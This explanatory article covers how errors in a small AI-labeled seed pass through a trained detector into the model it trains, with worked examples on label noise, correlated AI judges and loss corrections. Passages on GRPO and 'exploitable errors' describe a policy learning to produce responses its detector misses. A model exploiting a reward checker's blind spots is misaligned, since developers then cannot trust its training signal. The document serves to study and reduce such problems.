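# How errors in a small AI-labeled seed spread through a detector into the model it trains

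## The pipeline, its purpose and its kinds of error

After its basic training on large amounts of text, a language model usually goes through post-training, which shapes how it responds to people. Post-training relies on judgments of quality, such as that one answer is better than another or that a certain sentence is false. People used to supply nearly all of these judgments, but AI models now supply a large share. In some pipelines, a strong AI model judges only a small set of examples. A cheaper model learns to imitate those judgments and then supervises the rest of the training, which may involve many times more examples than the strong model labeled. The cheaper model also learns to imitate the strong model's mistakes. Some of those mistakes disappear before they reach the final model, some reach it unchanged, and some affect a larger share of its behavior than they did of the original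 labels.

### Why developers economize on labels

Human labels cost far more than AI labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of AI and human feedback, estimated that a preference label cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from a language model. The gap has since widened. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of an AI label at under a cent. According to *RM-Distiller* (2026), a paper on training the models that score responses, the cost and limited scalability of human annotation have increasingly moved researchers toward AI annotation.

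Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, tested whether cheaper labels produce worse models by spending the same budget on human and synthetic data. They trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, either on human preference data at $1.30 an example or on conversations that one AI model wrote and another judged, at one to two cents each. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. At every budget where they tried both, the models trained on synthetic data did as well as those trained on human data or better.

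Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then it stopped. Results from human data kept improving. At $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but on summarization they never caught up. A language model scored these comparisons, and it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the quality of the synthetic data limited the results, since one small model wrote every example and one judge labeled it. Their experiment does not separate the effect of the judge's mistakes from the effect of the examples being too similar, so the plateau only suggests that labeling errors played a part.

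Having the strong model judge everything often makes sense for quick comparisons of two short texts, when each label costs a cent. It gets expensive when each judgment takes more work, such as looking up every factual claim in a long answer, and when training needs a new judgment for every response the model produces. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) faced both conditions in *Features as Rewards*. They spent about $3,818 computing rewards with small detectors and estimated that using the labeling model instead would have cost $344,064.

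### From seed to policy

The process starts with a strong AI model, the teacher, which labels a small set of responses as good or bad. A bad response has the fault the developer wants to remove, such as an invented fact, a lie, or a program that does not run. This labeled set, the seed, typically holds a few thousand examples.

The developer then trains a detector on the seed to predict the teacher's label from the response. The detector may be an open language model of moderate size, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the internal activations of a larger model as input. Most detectors output a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the detector flags the response.

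Next, the detector runs on a much larger pool of unlabeled responses. Its output can be preference pairs, each made of two responses to one prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It can also be rewards, which are numbers that rate how good each response is. Finally, the developer trains the policy, the model it wants to improve, using only the detector's output and no further input from the teacher.

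A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a bad response that it does not flag, and a false alarm is a good response that it does flag. The catch rate is the share of bad responses that it flags, or one minus the miss rate. The same terms apply to the teacher when it labels the seed. "False positive" has opposite meanings in neighboring research fields. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), it means an honest response that a lie detector flags, which is a false alarm. In work on reward checkers, which accept or reject a model's answers during training, it means a bad answer that the checker accepts, which is a miss.

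Developers have two main ways of training the policy, and the difference between them matters for what becomes of an error. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised a method, known as DPO, that learns from a fixed collection of preference pairs. For each pair it compares the policy with a reference, usually a frozen copy of the model from which training began, and minimizes this loss:

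loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / ref(rejected)) ] )

Here π and ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to a response, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the policy can move from the reference. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, more strongly for pairs where the policy currently ranks the rejected response higher. DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no new text during training. If the detector marks a bad response as chosen, training raises its relative probability as it would for any other chosen response, but the set of such pairs stays fixed during training.

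On-policy reinforcement learning instead scores output freshly generated by the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy generates a group of answers (64 in the original work) and a reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive adjusted scores more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

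Suppose the group has four answers and the detector flags one of them. An unflagged answer earns 1 and a flagged one earns 0, so the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each unflagged answer then gets +0.58, and the flagged one gets −1.73. If one of the three unflagged answers is bad, it also gets +0.58, and the policy becomes more likely to write answers like it. The detector scores those answers too, so the policy can produce more and more of the responses on which the detector fails, whereas under DPO a miss is a fixed flaw in the data.

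Both approaches are in use today. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Ai2's Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 among the open models trained with DPO, and several of Nvidia's Nemotron models among those trained with online reinforcement learning.

### An early case: invented objects in image descriptions

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, built a pipeline of this kind for models that describe images and answer questions about them. Such models often mention things that are not in the picture, and researchers call these errors hallucinations. The main model the pipeline trained was LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

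To make the seed, Xiao and colleagues generated image descriptions and answers to reasoning questions, then had GPT-4 and GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images) label them sentence by sentence. In the first version of their paper, the seed has 6,000 responses, 5,000 of them descriptions and 1,000 reasoning answers. GPT-4 labeled the descriptions without seeing the images, using written lists of the objects in each one. The lists came from the annotations of an existing image dataset, and the researchers considered them a more accurate basis for labeling than the images themselves. GPT-4V labeled the reasoning answers from the images. For each hallucination, the labeling model gave a type (object, attribute or relationship), a severity from one to three, and its reasons for both.

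The detector, an open vision-language model built around a language model of 34 billion parameters, was cheaper than GPT-4V but not small. Xiao and colleagues trained it on 1.2 clean sentences for every hallucinated one, having found that this ratio clearly affected its performance. The detector then listed the hallucinations in new responses, and a second open model, LLaVA with no further training, rewrote each response to remove the listed ones. The original became the rejected response in a preference pair, and the rewrite became the chosen one. For the last stage, Xiao and colleagues used a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with severe hallucinations.

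Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 such pairs at $600. The same number would have cost $1,600 with GPT-4V as the annotator and $4,800 with human annotators.

The detector also outscored GPT-4V on two benchmarks. On MHaluBench it judged 85.6% of claims correctly, against 81.9% for GPT-4V with external visual tools and 79.3% for GPT-4V on its own. On MFHaluBench, a small set that the researchers labeled by hand, the detector scored 87.3% and GPT-4V 63.3%. The detector is not necessarily more accurate than the seed's labels, because in these tests GPT-4V worked from the images, without the object lists that GPT-4 used for five-sixths of the seed.

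The detector's lead over GPT-4V also comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms. The published MFHaluBench percentages fit a set of 81 hallucinated segments and 69 clean ones. With those counts, GPT-4V missed one hallucination and falsely flagged 54 clean segments, while the detector missed nine and falsely flagged ten. The fuller results in the first version of the paper show a milder form of the same pattern on MHaluBench, where GPT-4V with tools caught 85.3% of hallucinated claims and the detector 83.9%, with false alarm rates of about 22% and 12%. The detector is clearly more accurate overall, but it misses more hallucinations, and those misses let bad responses through as good examples.

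Even so, the policy improved a great deal. On Object HalBench, a test that uses detailed image descriptions, the share of responses with hallucinated objects fell from 46.3% to 5.3%, well below GPT-4V's 13.6%. (This is a relative fall of 89%, larger than the 76.3% in the paper's abstract.) When the rewriting model revised responses without a list of hallucinations, the share fell only to 42.1%, so the detector's flags account for about 37 of the 41 points. The severity weights added little, since ordinary DPO reached 6.7% without them.

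The responses also became slightly less complete. On AMBER, another benchmark, the share of an image's objects that the responses covered fell from 51.0% to 47.3%, and the first version of the paper reports that responses became about a fifth shorter. A policy that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong, which probably explains some of the improvement. But coverage fell by less than four points, too little to explain most of it.

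The gains were also uneven. They were largest for the existence and number of objects, and limited for relations and actions, such as which person is holding what. Xiao and colleagues think this is likely because relationship hallucinations were scarce in the preference data and are harder to fix. The rewriting step removed what the detector had listed, so these errors may be rare in the pairs because the original model seldom made them, or because the detector seldom caught them. The paper does not separate these two causes. More responses would help with the first, but the second needs better labels.

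Later systems use the same design with different components. For instance, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro label factual claims, trained probes to imitate its labels, and rewarded the policy with the probes' scores.

### Random and systematic errors

An error rate alone does not tell a developer whether the errors will reach the policy. It also matters what the errors depend on.

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad. A teacher that makes only random errors might miss 5% of bad responses and falsely flag 2% of good ones, but which ones it gets wrong is due to chance. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the prompt or response, so it recurs wherever that feature appears, as when a teacher marks down short answers regardless of their content.

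As a rule of thumb, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human preference data as noisier but less biased than AI preference data, meaning that people make more random errors and AI models make more systematic ones. The rule has exceptions. Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on one widely used set of human preferences were much worse than models trained on another, and that the usual cleaning steps did not help.

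AI labels can have little random noise and still be wrong. For each pair of responses, Banerjee and colleagues asked their judge for 32 verdicts, shuffling the order of the two responses, and took the majority. On average, about 92% of the verdicts on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, and 88% on a summarization pair. This voting removes much of the random error, but it cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes in all 32 verdicts. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a judge's consistency does not show that it reflects human preferences.

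A blind spot is a kind of bad response that a labeler or detector consistently passes as good. For example, a teacher that cannot look up dates may have a blind spot for wrong dates, and a detector that learns from its labels may acquire the same one.

Whether a miss does further damage also depends on the policy. An exploitable error is a miss that the policy can learn to cause and is rewarded for. For this to happen, the detector's misses must correlate with something the policy can control, such as a topic, a format or a confident tone. A blind spot is harmless as long as the policy doesn't commit the fault that the detector misses.

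To find a blind spot, a developer needs an independent label, one from a source that does not share the teacher's mistakes. An expert can supply one by checking a response against primary evidence. Rerunning the same teacher does not produce an independent label, and using a different AI model may not either if it has the same gaps in its knowledge. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4V rate the severity of the trained policy's remaining hallucinations. GPT-4V had also labeled part of their seed, so its ratings are not independent, though they may still be right.

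### A seed of 2,000 responses

Suppose, for example, that a developer wants a policy that makes fewer factual errors, and has a teacher label 2,000 responses as the seed. Of these, 400 are actually bad and 1,600 are good. Forty of the bad responses contain a wrong date, and the teacher labels all 40 as good. The other 360 have faults the teacher can recognize, but it mislabels a random 5% of them as good. It also mislabels a random 5% of the good responses as bad.

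| True content | Responses | Teacher's label: bad | Teacher's label: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Other fault | 360 | 342 | 18 |
| No fault | 1,600 | 80 | 1,520 |
| Total | 2,000 | 422 | 1,578 |

The teacher gets 138 labels wrong, or 6.9%. It catches 342 of the 400 faults, or 85.5%, including 95% of the ordinary faults but none of the wrong dates.

The 80 false alarms are the largest group of errors, and they are random, as are the 18 ordinary misses. The 40 wrong dates make up only 2% of the seed and 29% of the wrong labels, so a developer who sees an overall accuracy of 93.1% has little reason to suspect them. A second pass by the same teacher wouldn't reveal them either, because the teacher would label them "good" both times. The 98 random errors, however, would mostly fall on different responses the second time, so the disagreements between the two passes would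 show the developer where to look for them.

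## Labeling the seed: choosing teachers and estimating their mistakes

The teacher in the example mislabels 138 of 2,000 responses. The remedies available to a developer depend on why the labels are wrong. The instruction may have been ambiguous, software may have recorded a correct judgment as the wrong label, or the teacher may have lacked the knowledge to judge the response.

### Why labels go wrong

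*UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a preference dataset in which GPT-4 scored other models' responses. To reduce ambiguity, its developers had GPT-4 rate instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, using written criteria, and write a detailed critique before each score. But training with DPO needs pairs, so a popular "binarized" version of the dataset reduces the scores to one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. As *Helpful or Safe?* points out, this forces a choice between values whenever the more helpful response is also the less safe one. Two careful labelers can then disagree without either making a mistake, and a stronger teacher wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The developer has to decide which quality matters more and write that into the instruction.

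The same dataset also had a processing fault. Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the chosen responses by score and found that some had the top score of 10 despite a harshly negative critique from GPT-4. This mismatch suggests that the error probably arose in recording the score rather than in judging the response. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 cases.

The way the pairs were built made these errors more harmful. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the binarized version uses the highest-scored of four responses as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. A bad response with a false 10 therefore scores at least as high as every other response to its prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. A good response with a falsely low score does less damage because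 it is rejected only about a third of the time.

Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four separate ratings, which changed the chosen response in about half the pairs, and trained a model called Notus on the result. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the preference data is the only difference between Notus and Zephyr, an earlier model trained on the original scores. Notus did slightly better on one chat benchmark (a win rate of 91.4% against 90.6%) and slightly worse on another (7.30 against 7.34). This comparison doesn't isolate the damage from the false 10s, because using the averages also changed thousands of pairs the fault had not affected.

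*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fault in software that extracts answers to multiple-choice questions. The prompt asked for the answer on its own line, but the software took whichever option the response mentioned last. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the software took an option from the explanation. On one test, this gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points. The same mistake in reading a teacher's verdicts would produce systematic errors, because it would affect long explanations but not short ones. Developers can find such a fault with little effort by reading the teacher's full answers next to the recorded labels, and one correction to the software removes all the errors it caused.

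Clear instructions and sound software don't help a teacher that lacks the relevant knowledge, as with the 40 wrong dates in the example. These errors tend to cluster in difficult material. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a checker that had no reference answers. It rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. A teacher that did well on last year's responses may therefore do much worse on a better model's.

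### What the teacher gets, what it may answer, and which examples it labels

The most direct remedy for a teacher's missing knowledge is to supply it. Xiao and colleagues did this by giving GPT-4 lists of the objects in each image. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did it for mathematics. They gave their teacher, a large open model, a problem, the correct answer and two attempted solutions, and had it pick the more trustworthy solution. A teacher that has the answer doesn't need to solve the problem, but it can still misjudge the reasoning. It will also repeat any error in the material it is given. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that the reference material is wrong for 11% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, which rates individual steps in mathematical solutions.

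Developers also choose what the teacher may answer. A teacher that must pick a winner in every pair will do so even when the responses are equally good. GPT-4 often gave both responses in an UltraFeedback pair the same score, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), and its judgments matched people's only 59% to 68% of the time. Li and colleagues let their teacher call two solutions equally good or equally bad. They also asked for eight verdicts on each pair and kept the pair only if at least five matched, which left 77,657 of 90,970 pairs, or 85%.

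An "unsure" option and a voting threshold both remove labels that are little better than chance, but they don't remove mistakes that the teacher makes every time. They can also remove many of the difficult examples, which leaves the detector with less training data on the cases where it needs it most.

Probabilities preserve more information than hard labels such as "good" or "bad". *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that assign an answer probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. They nearly agree, but their hard labels are opposites. Models at 0.51 and 0.99 have the same hard label but very different confidence. With probabilities, a developer can give borderline examples less weight instead of discarding them. This reduces the influence of near-random labels, but a teacher that has learned a wrong date may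 well give a high probability to the wrong label.

Sampling determines which faults appear in the seed often enough for a detector to learn them. Li and colleagues sorted problems into four levels of difficulty, according to how often models solved them, and generated more solutions to the harder ones. They also included 12,886 pairs in which a smaller model was right and a larger one wrong, so that a model trained on the labels couldn't just learn to prefer the larger model's style. Such sampling reduces the detector mistakes caused by too few examples, but it doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes. If the seed in the example held 400 wrong dates instead of 40, the teacher would label all 400 as good.

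### Letting the teacher name several labels

An unsure teacher can also list every label that might be right. Xia, Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, a much weaker teacher than current models, in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025). Their six text classification tasks included deciding whether a question asks about a person, a place, a number or one of three other things. Asking for all possible labels produced the right one more often than asking for a single label, by 14 to 27 percentage points on three of the tasks. A longer list is bound to include the right label more often, so Xia and colleagues also measured how much the lists narrowed the choice. A score combining the two measures also improved.

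A smaller student model then learns which label in each list is right. Training starts with equal weight on all the candidates, then uses the student's predictions as the weights, rescaled to add up to one. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before exceptions, so the label that fits the pattern gradually gains weight. When the student's preferred label isn't on the list, the method leaves the example out unless the student becomes very confident, in which case it trains on the student's label.

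On all six tasks, students trained on candidate labels did better than students trained on single labels. The accuracy on test data for four of the tasks, in percent, was:

| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | Student, single labels | Student, candidate labels | Training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 72.2 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 97.8 |
| Banking queries | 68.4 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 93.3 |
| Sentences from medical trials | 61.8 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 84.5 |
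| Encyclopedia topics | 93.9 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 98.8 |

Xia and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the improvement. In a simplified model with unlimited data, a student trained on the teacher's two most likely labels gets every training example right as long as the true label remains more common than any single wrong one. A student trained on only the most likely label does so only if the true label is more common by a clear margin.

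Candidate labels help when the teacher is unsure and the right label is among its guesses. Large gaps remain on three of these tasks, so this is often not enough. The method also needs more than two possible labels, because if the only labels are "good" and "bad", a teacher that lists both gives no information. A developer could have the teacher choose among types of fault instead, but a teacher that is confident a wrong date is correct would still list only "no fault".

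### Why one error rate is not enough

The overall error rate of 6.9% in the example combines two labels that are not equally reliable. Of the 422 responses labeled bad, 80 are actually good, so this label is wrong 19% of the time. Of the 1,578 labeled good, only 58 are actually bad, or 3.7%, but 40 of those 58 contain a wrong date. A different teacher that labeled 138 good responses as bad, but no bad responses as good, would have the same overall error rate.

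The error rate can fall while the most persistent errors remain. If the developer takes the majority label from three runs of the teacher, and its random errors are independent between runs, a response with a 5% chance of a wrong label in each run has a 0.7% chance of a wrong majority label. The 98 random errors shrink to about 14, and the total error rate falls from 6.9% to 2.7%. All 40 wrong dates remain and now make up about three-quarters of the wrong labels. How much each kind of error matters later depends on the detector, which can average out many random errors but has no labels that contradict the wrong dates.

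### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The example gives the true labels, but a real developer doesn't have them. Weak supervision, a family of methods for training on imperfect labels, can estimate how accurate several labelers are from how often they agree. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each labeler confuses one label with another. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to the labelers that appear more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

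Data programming, the approach behind the Snorkel software, applies the same idea to labelers that are short programs, such as a rule that flags any response with a broken link. Each program can label an example or abstain. The method estimates the programs' accuracies and combines their outputs into a probability for each example, and the developer trains a model on those probabilities.

How often labelers agree can reveal how accurate they are. For example, labelers A, B and C mark responses as good or bad, and each is as accurate on good responses as on bad ones. Their true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, but the developer sees only their labels. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of responses. A and C agree on 66%, and B and C on 62%.

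Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the errors are independent, each of these numbers is the product of two factors, one for each labeler in the pair, and a labeler's factor is twice its accuracy minus one. The developer can therefore isolate A's accuracy, a:

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so a is 0.9, which is correct. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies. (The root could also be −0.8, for an accuracy of 10%, so the developer must assume that the labelers do better than chance.)

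This calculation depends on conditional independence. Among responses with the same true label, a mistake by one labeler must not make a mistake by another more or less likely.

Suppose instead that C is the same model as B with a slightly different prompt, and that the two always give the same label. Both are 80% accurate, and A still agrees with each of them 74% of the time. The formula now gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 74%. A is the most accurate of the three, but it gets the lowest estimate because B and C make the same mistakes.

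Even a much smaller overlap can mislead. Suppose three teachers label the 2,000 responses in the example. All three label the 40 responses with wrong dates as good, and each independently mislabels a random 5% of the rest. Any two teachers then agree on about 90.7% of the responses, from which the formula estimates an accuracy of 95.1%. Their true accuracy is 93.1%. The estimate is two points too high because the teachers agree on the 40 wrong dates, and the formula counts that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

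### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much AI labelers overlap in practice. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which every item already had labels from 100 people. In two of the datasets, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli treated the majority human label as correct.

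To summarize the overlap, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If n judges have equally variable errors, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, then the average error of the panel varies as much as it would for this number of independent judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges are worth nine votes when r is zero, but only one when r is one. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 on the first dataset, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes. On RewardBench, a test of preference judgments, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Adding judges can't raise the number of votes above 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.391 even hundreds of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes.

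On the first dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On the second, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7% on the first dataset, below the plain majority vote, and was never more than a point better than the majority vote on the other datasets.

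On the items where all nine judges disagreed with the human majority, 51% of their verdicts were "contradiction", a label the majority chose for only 16.5% of all items. Kohli simulated independent judges that found the same items hard, and this shared difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the first dataset, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors to 0.456. Human labels also overlap, but less, and Kohli estimated that ten of them were worth four to six independent votes.

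Newer models are more accurate, but their mistakes overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.41 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation among frontier judges barely changed after adjusting for how hard the pairs were for weaker models.

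Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to see which judges fail together.

### Choosing teachers whose mistakes differ

Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies makes their votes more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labeling e-commerce data, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its panel of 21 judges was worth about 2.6 independent votes, though it outperformed every individual member. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the judges came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found no advantage on RewardBench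 in using frontier models from different providers.

Mixing strong and weak models made more difference. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier judges and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier judges raised the panel's worth from 1.88 to 3.83 independent votes. The added votes didn't always improve the labels, because the open models were right only about 66% of the time. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% alone. On a safety dataset where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

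Goel and colleagues developed a more detailed measure of similarity, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA measures agreement beyond that level:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options and always put all their probability on one option. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they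 actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. Unlike a simple correlation of errors, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

With this measure, Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They had nine judges grade the open-ended answers of 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was ten points more accurate when the same questions were multiple-choice. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity still correlated with score for all nine judges, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A teacher is therefore likely to be too lenient when it labels responses written by a similar model.

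Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, in 12 pairings across 15 tasks. The students improved more when their mistakes differed from the labeler's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy. In a comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, so they don't establish why the mistakes converge. The high overlap that Hossain and colleagues found among frontier judges fits this trend.

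For most seeds, one strong teacher with good evidence is a sensible starting point. A second labeler helps most if it works from different information. In the example, a simple program that only looks up dates and catches 80% of the wrong ones would find 32 of the 40.

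## Training the detector: which label errors average out

A detector learns how often the teacher labels each kind of response as bad. A single wrong label therefore does little harm if the teacher labels most similar responses correctly. Label-noise theory, the statistics of learning from partly wrong labels, makes this precise.

### What random errors do to the labels

Take a response whose true chance of being bad, given everything the detector can observe about it, is p. For a clear-cut response, p is 0 or 1. The teacher has a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate m, and there are two ways it can label the response bad. Either the response is bad and the teacher catches it, with probability (1 − m)p, or the response is good and the teacher raises a false alarm, with probability a(1 − p). Together:

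chance of a "bad" label = (1 − m)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − m)p

Except on the wrong dates, the teacher in the example mislabels 5% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. If a response has probability p of being bad, the teacher labels it "bad" with probability 0.05 + 0.9p, which ranges from 5% for a certainly good response to 95% for a certainly bad one.

As long as a + m is below one, responses that are more likely to be bad are also more likely to get a "bad" label, so a detector that learns the label frequencies ranks responses in the right order. If a + m equals one, every response has the same chance of a "bad" label, and the labels carry no information. If a + m is above one, the detector ranks responses in reverse order.

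The detector also needs a cutoff for flagging responses. An obvious choice is one half, which flags a response when "bad" is its more likely label. This works if a and m are equal, because the chance of a "bad" label is then above one half exactly when p is.

A detector with a cutoff of one half can go wrong if the teacher's false-flag rate, a, differs from its miss rate, m. Consider a lenient teacher that falsely flags 2% of good responses and misses 30% of bad ones. If a response has probability p of being bad, this teacher labels it "bad" with probability 0.02 + 0.68p. A response that is 60% likely to be bad gets that label only 43% of the time, so the detector passes it. The detector flags a response only if p is above 71%. To flag everything that is more likely bad than good, the developer would have to lower the cutoff to (1 + a − m)/2, or 36%. Clear-cut responses are less sensitive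 to the cutoff, since this teacher still labels 70% of the certainly bad ones correctly. But if the miss rate were above 50%, a detector with a cutoff of one half would flag nothing.

A detector can therefore be more accurate than its teacher. If it had unlimited data like the example's seed and could recognize the faults, it would flag every ordinary fault, even though the teacher mislabels 5% of them, and would flag no faultless responses. On the 2,000 responses, it would catch 360 of the 400 faults, or 90%, while the teacher caught 85.5%. Its accuracy would be 98%, compared with the teacher's 93.1%, and its only errors would be missing the 40 wrong dates. A real detector trained on 2,000 labels would be less accurate than this.

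### Correcting the loss

A detector trains by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how far its score is from the label. As Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), a developer who knows a and m can change the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on the true labels. If L(bad) and L(good) are the ordinary losses for the two labels, the corrected ones are:

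corrected loss for a "bad" label = [(1 − a) L(bad) − m L(good)] / (1 − a − m)

corrected loss for a "good" label = [(1 − m) L(good) − a L(bad)] / (1 − a − m)

Suppose the detector gives a certainly bad response a score of 0.8, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label is "bad" and 1.61 if it is "good". The lenient teacher labels 30% of such responses "good", so the loss averages 0.64, nearly three times its value with true labels, and training pushes the score down toward 0.7. The corrected losses are −0.39 for "bad" and 1.65 for "good". Their average, 0.7 × (−0.39) + 0.3 × 1.65, is 0.22, the same as with true labels.

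The correction can be far off on a single example, so it works better with many labels than with few. It doesn't identify which labels are wrong. In one test on synthetic data, Natarajan and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels and still reached over 88% accuracy. They also showed that weighting mistakes on the two labels differently has the same effect as moving the cutoff to (1 + a − m)/2.

Developers rarely know a and m, but they can use the formula to estimate them. A certainly good response gets a "bad" label with probability a, the lowest probability for any response. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) therefore estimates a as the lowest probability of a "bad" label anywhere in the data, and m as the lowest probability of a "good" label. This requires data with both clearly good and clearly bad responses, and good estimates of the label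 probabilities. Liu and Tao found that ordinary probabilistic classifiers did not estimate these probabilities well.

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test for whether a and m differ. Experts pick examples that are equally likely to be good or bad, and the developer scores them with a logistic regression trained on the noisy labels. If the two error rates are equal, the scores should average about 50%. With the lenient teacher, they would average 36%. The hard part is finding examples that are so evenly balanced.

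The same correction works for preference pairs, where an error swaps the chosen and rejected responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for DPO with a single error rate e:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the pair as labeled − e × loss for the pair swapped] / (1 − 2e)

At an error rate of 50% the denominator is zero, because the labels are pure noise. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

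### What random errors cost a small seed

Even when random errors leave the best detector unchanged, they make it harder to find. Suppose responses with a certain feature are bad 10 percentage points more often than responses without it. If the teacher mislabels 20% of good responses (a = 0.2) and 20% of bad ones (m = 0.2), the shares of "bad" labels differ by only 6 points, because the errors multiply the difference by 1 − a − m, which is 0.6.

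The sampling error in a measured share falls with the square root of the number of labels. To detect a gap 0.6 times as wide with the same confidence, the developer therefore needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²). In general, when both error rates equal e, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Random error rate | Labels needed to match 2,000 correct ones | Correct labels that 2,000 noisy ones are worth |
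|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,469 | 1,620 |
| 20% | 5,556 | 720 |
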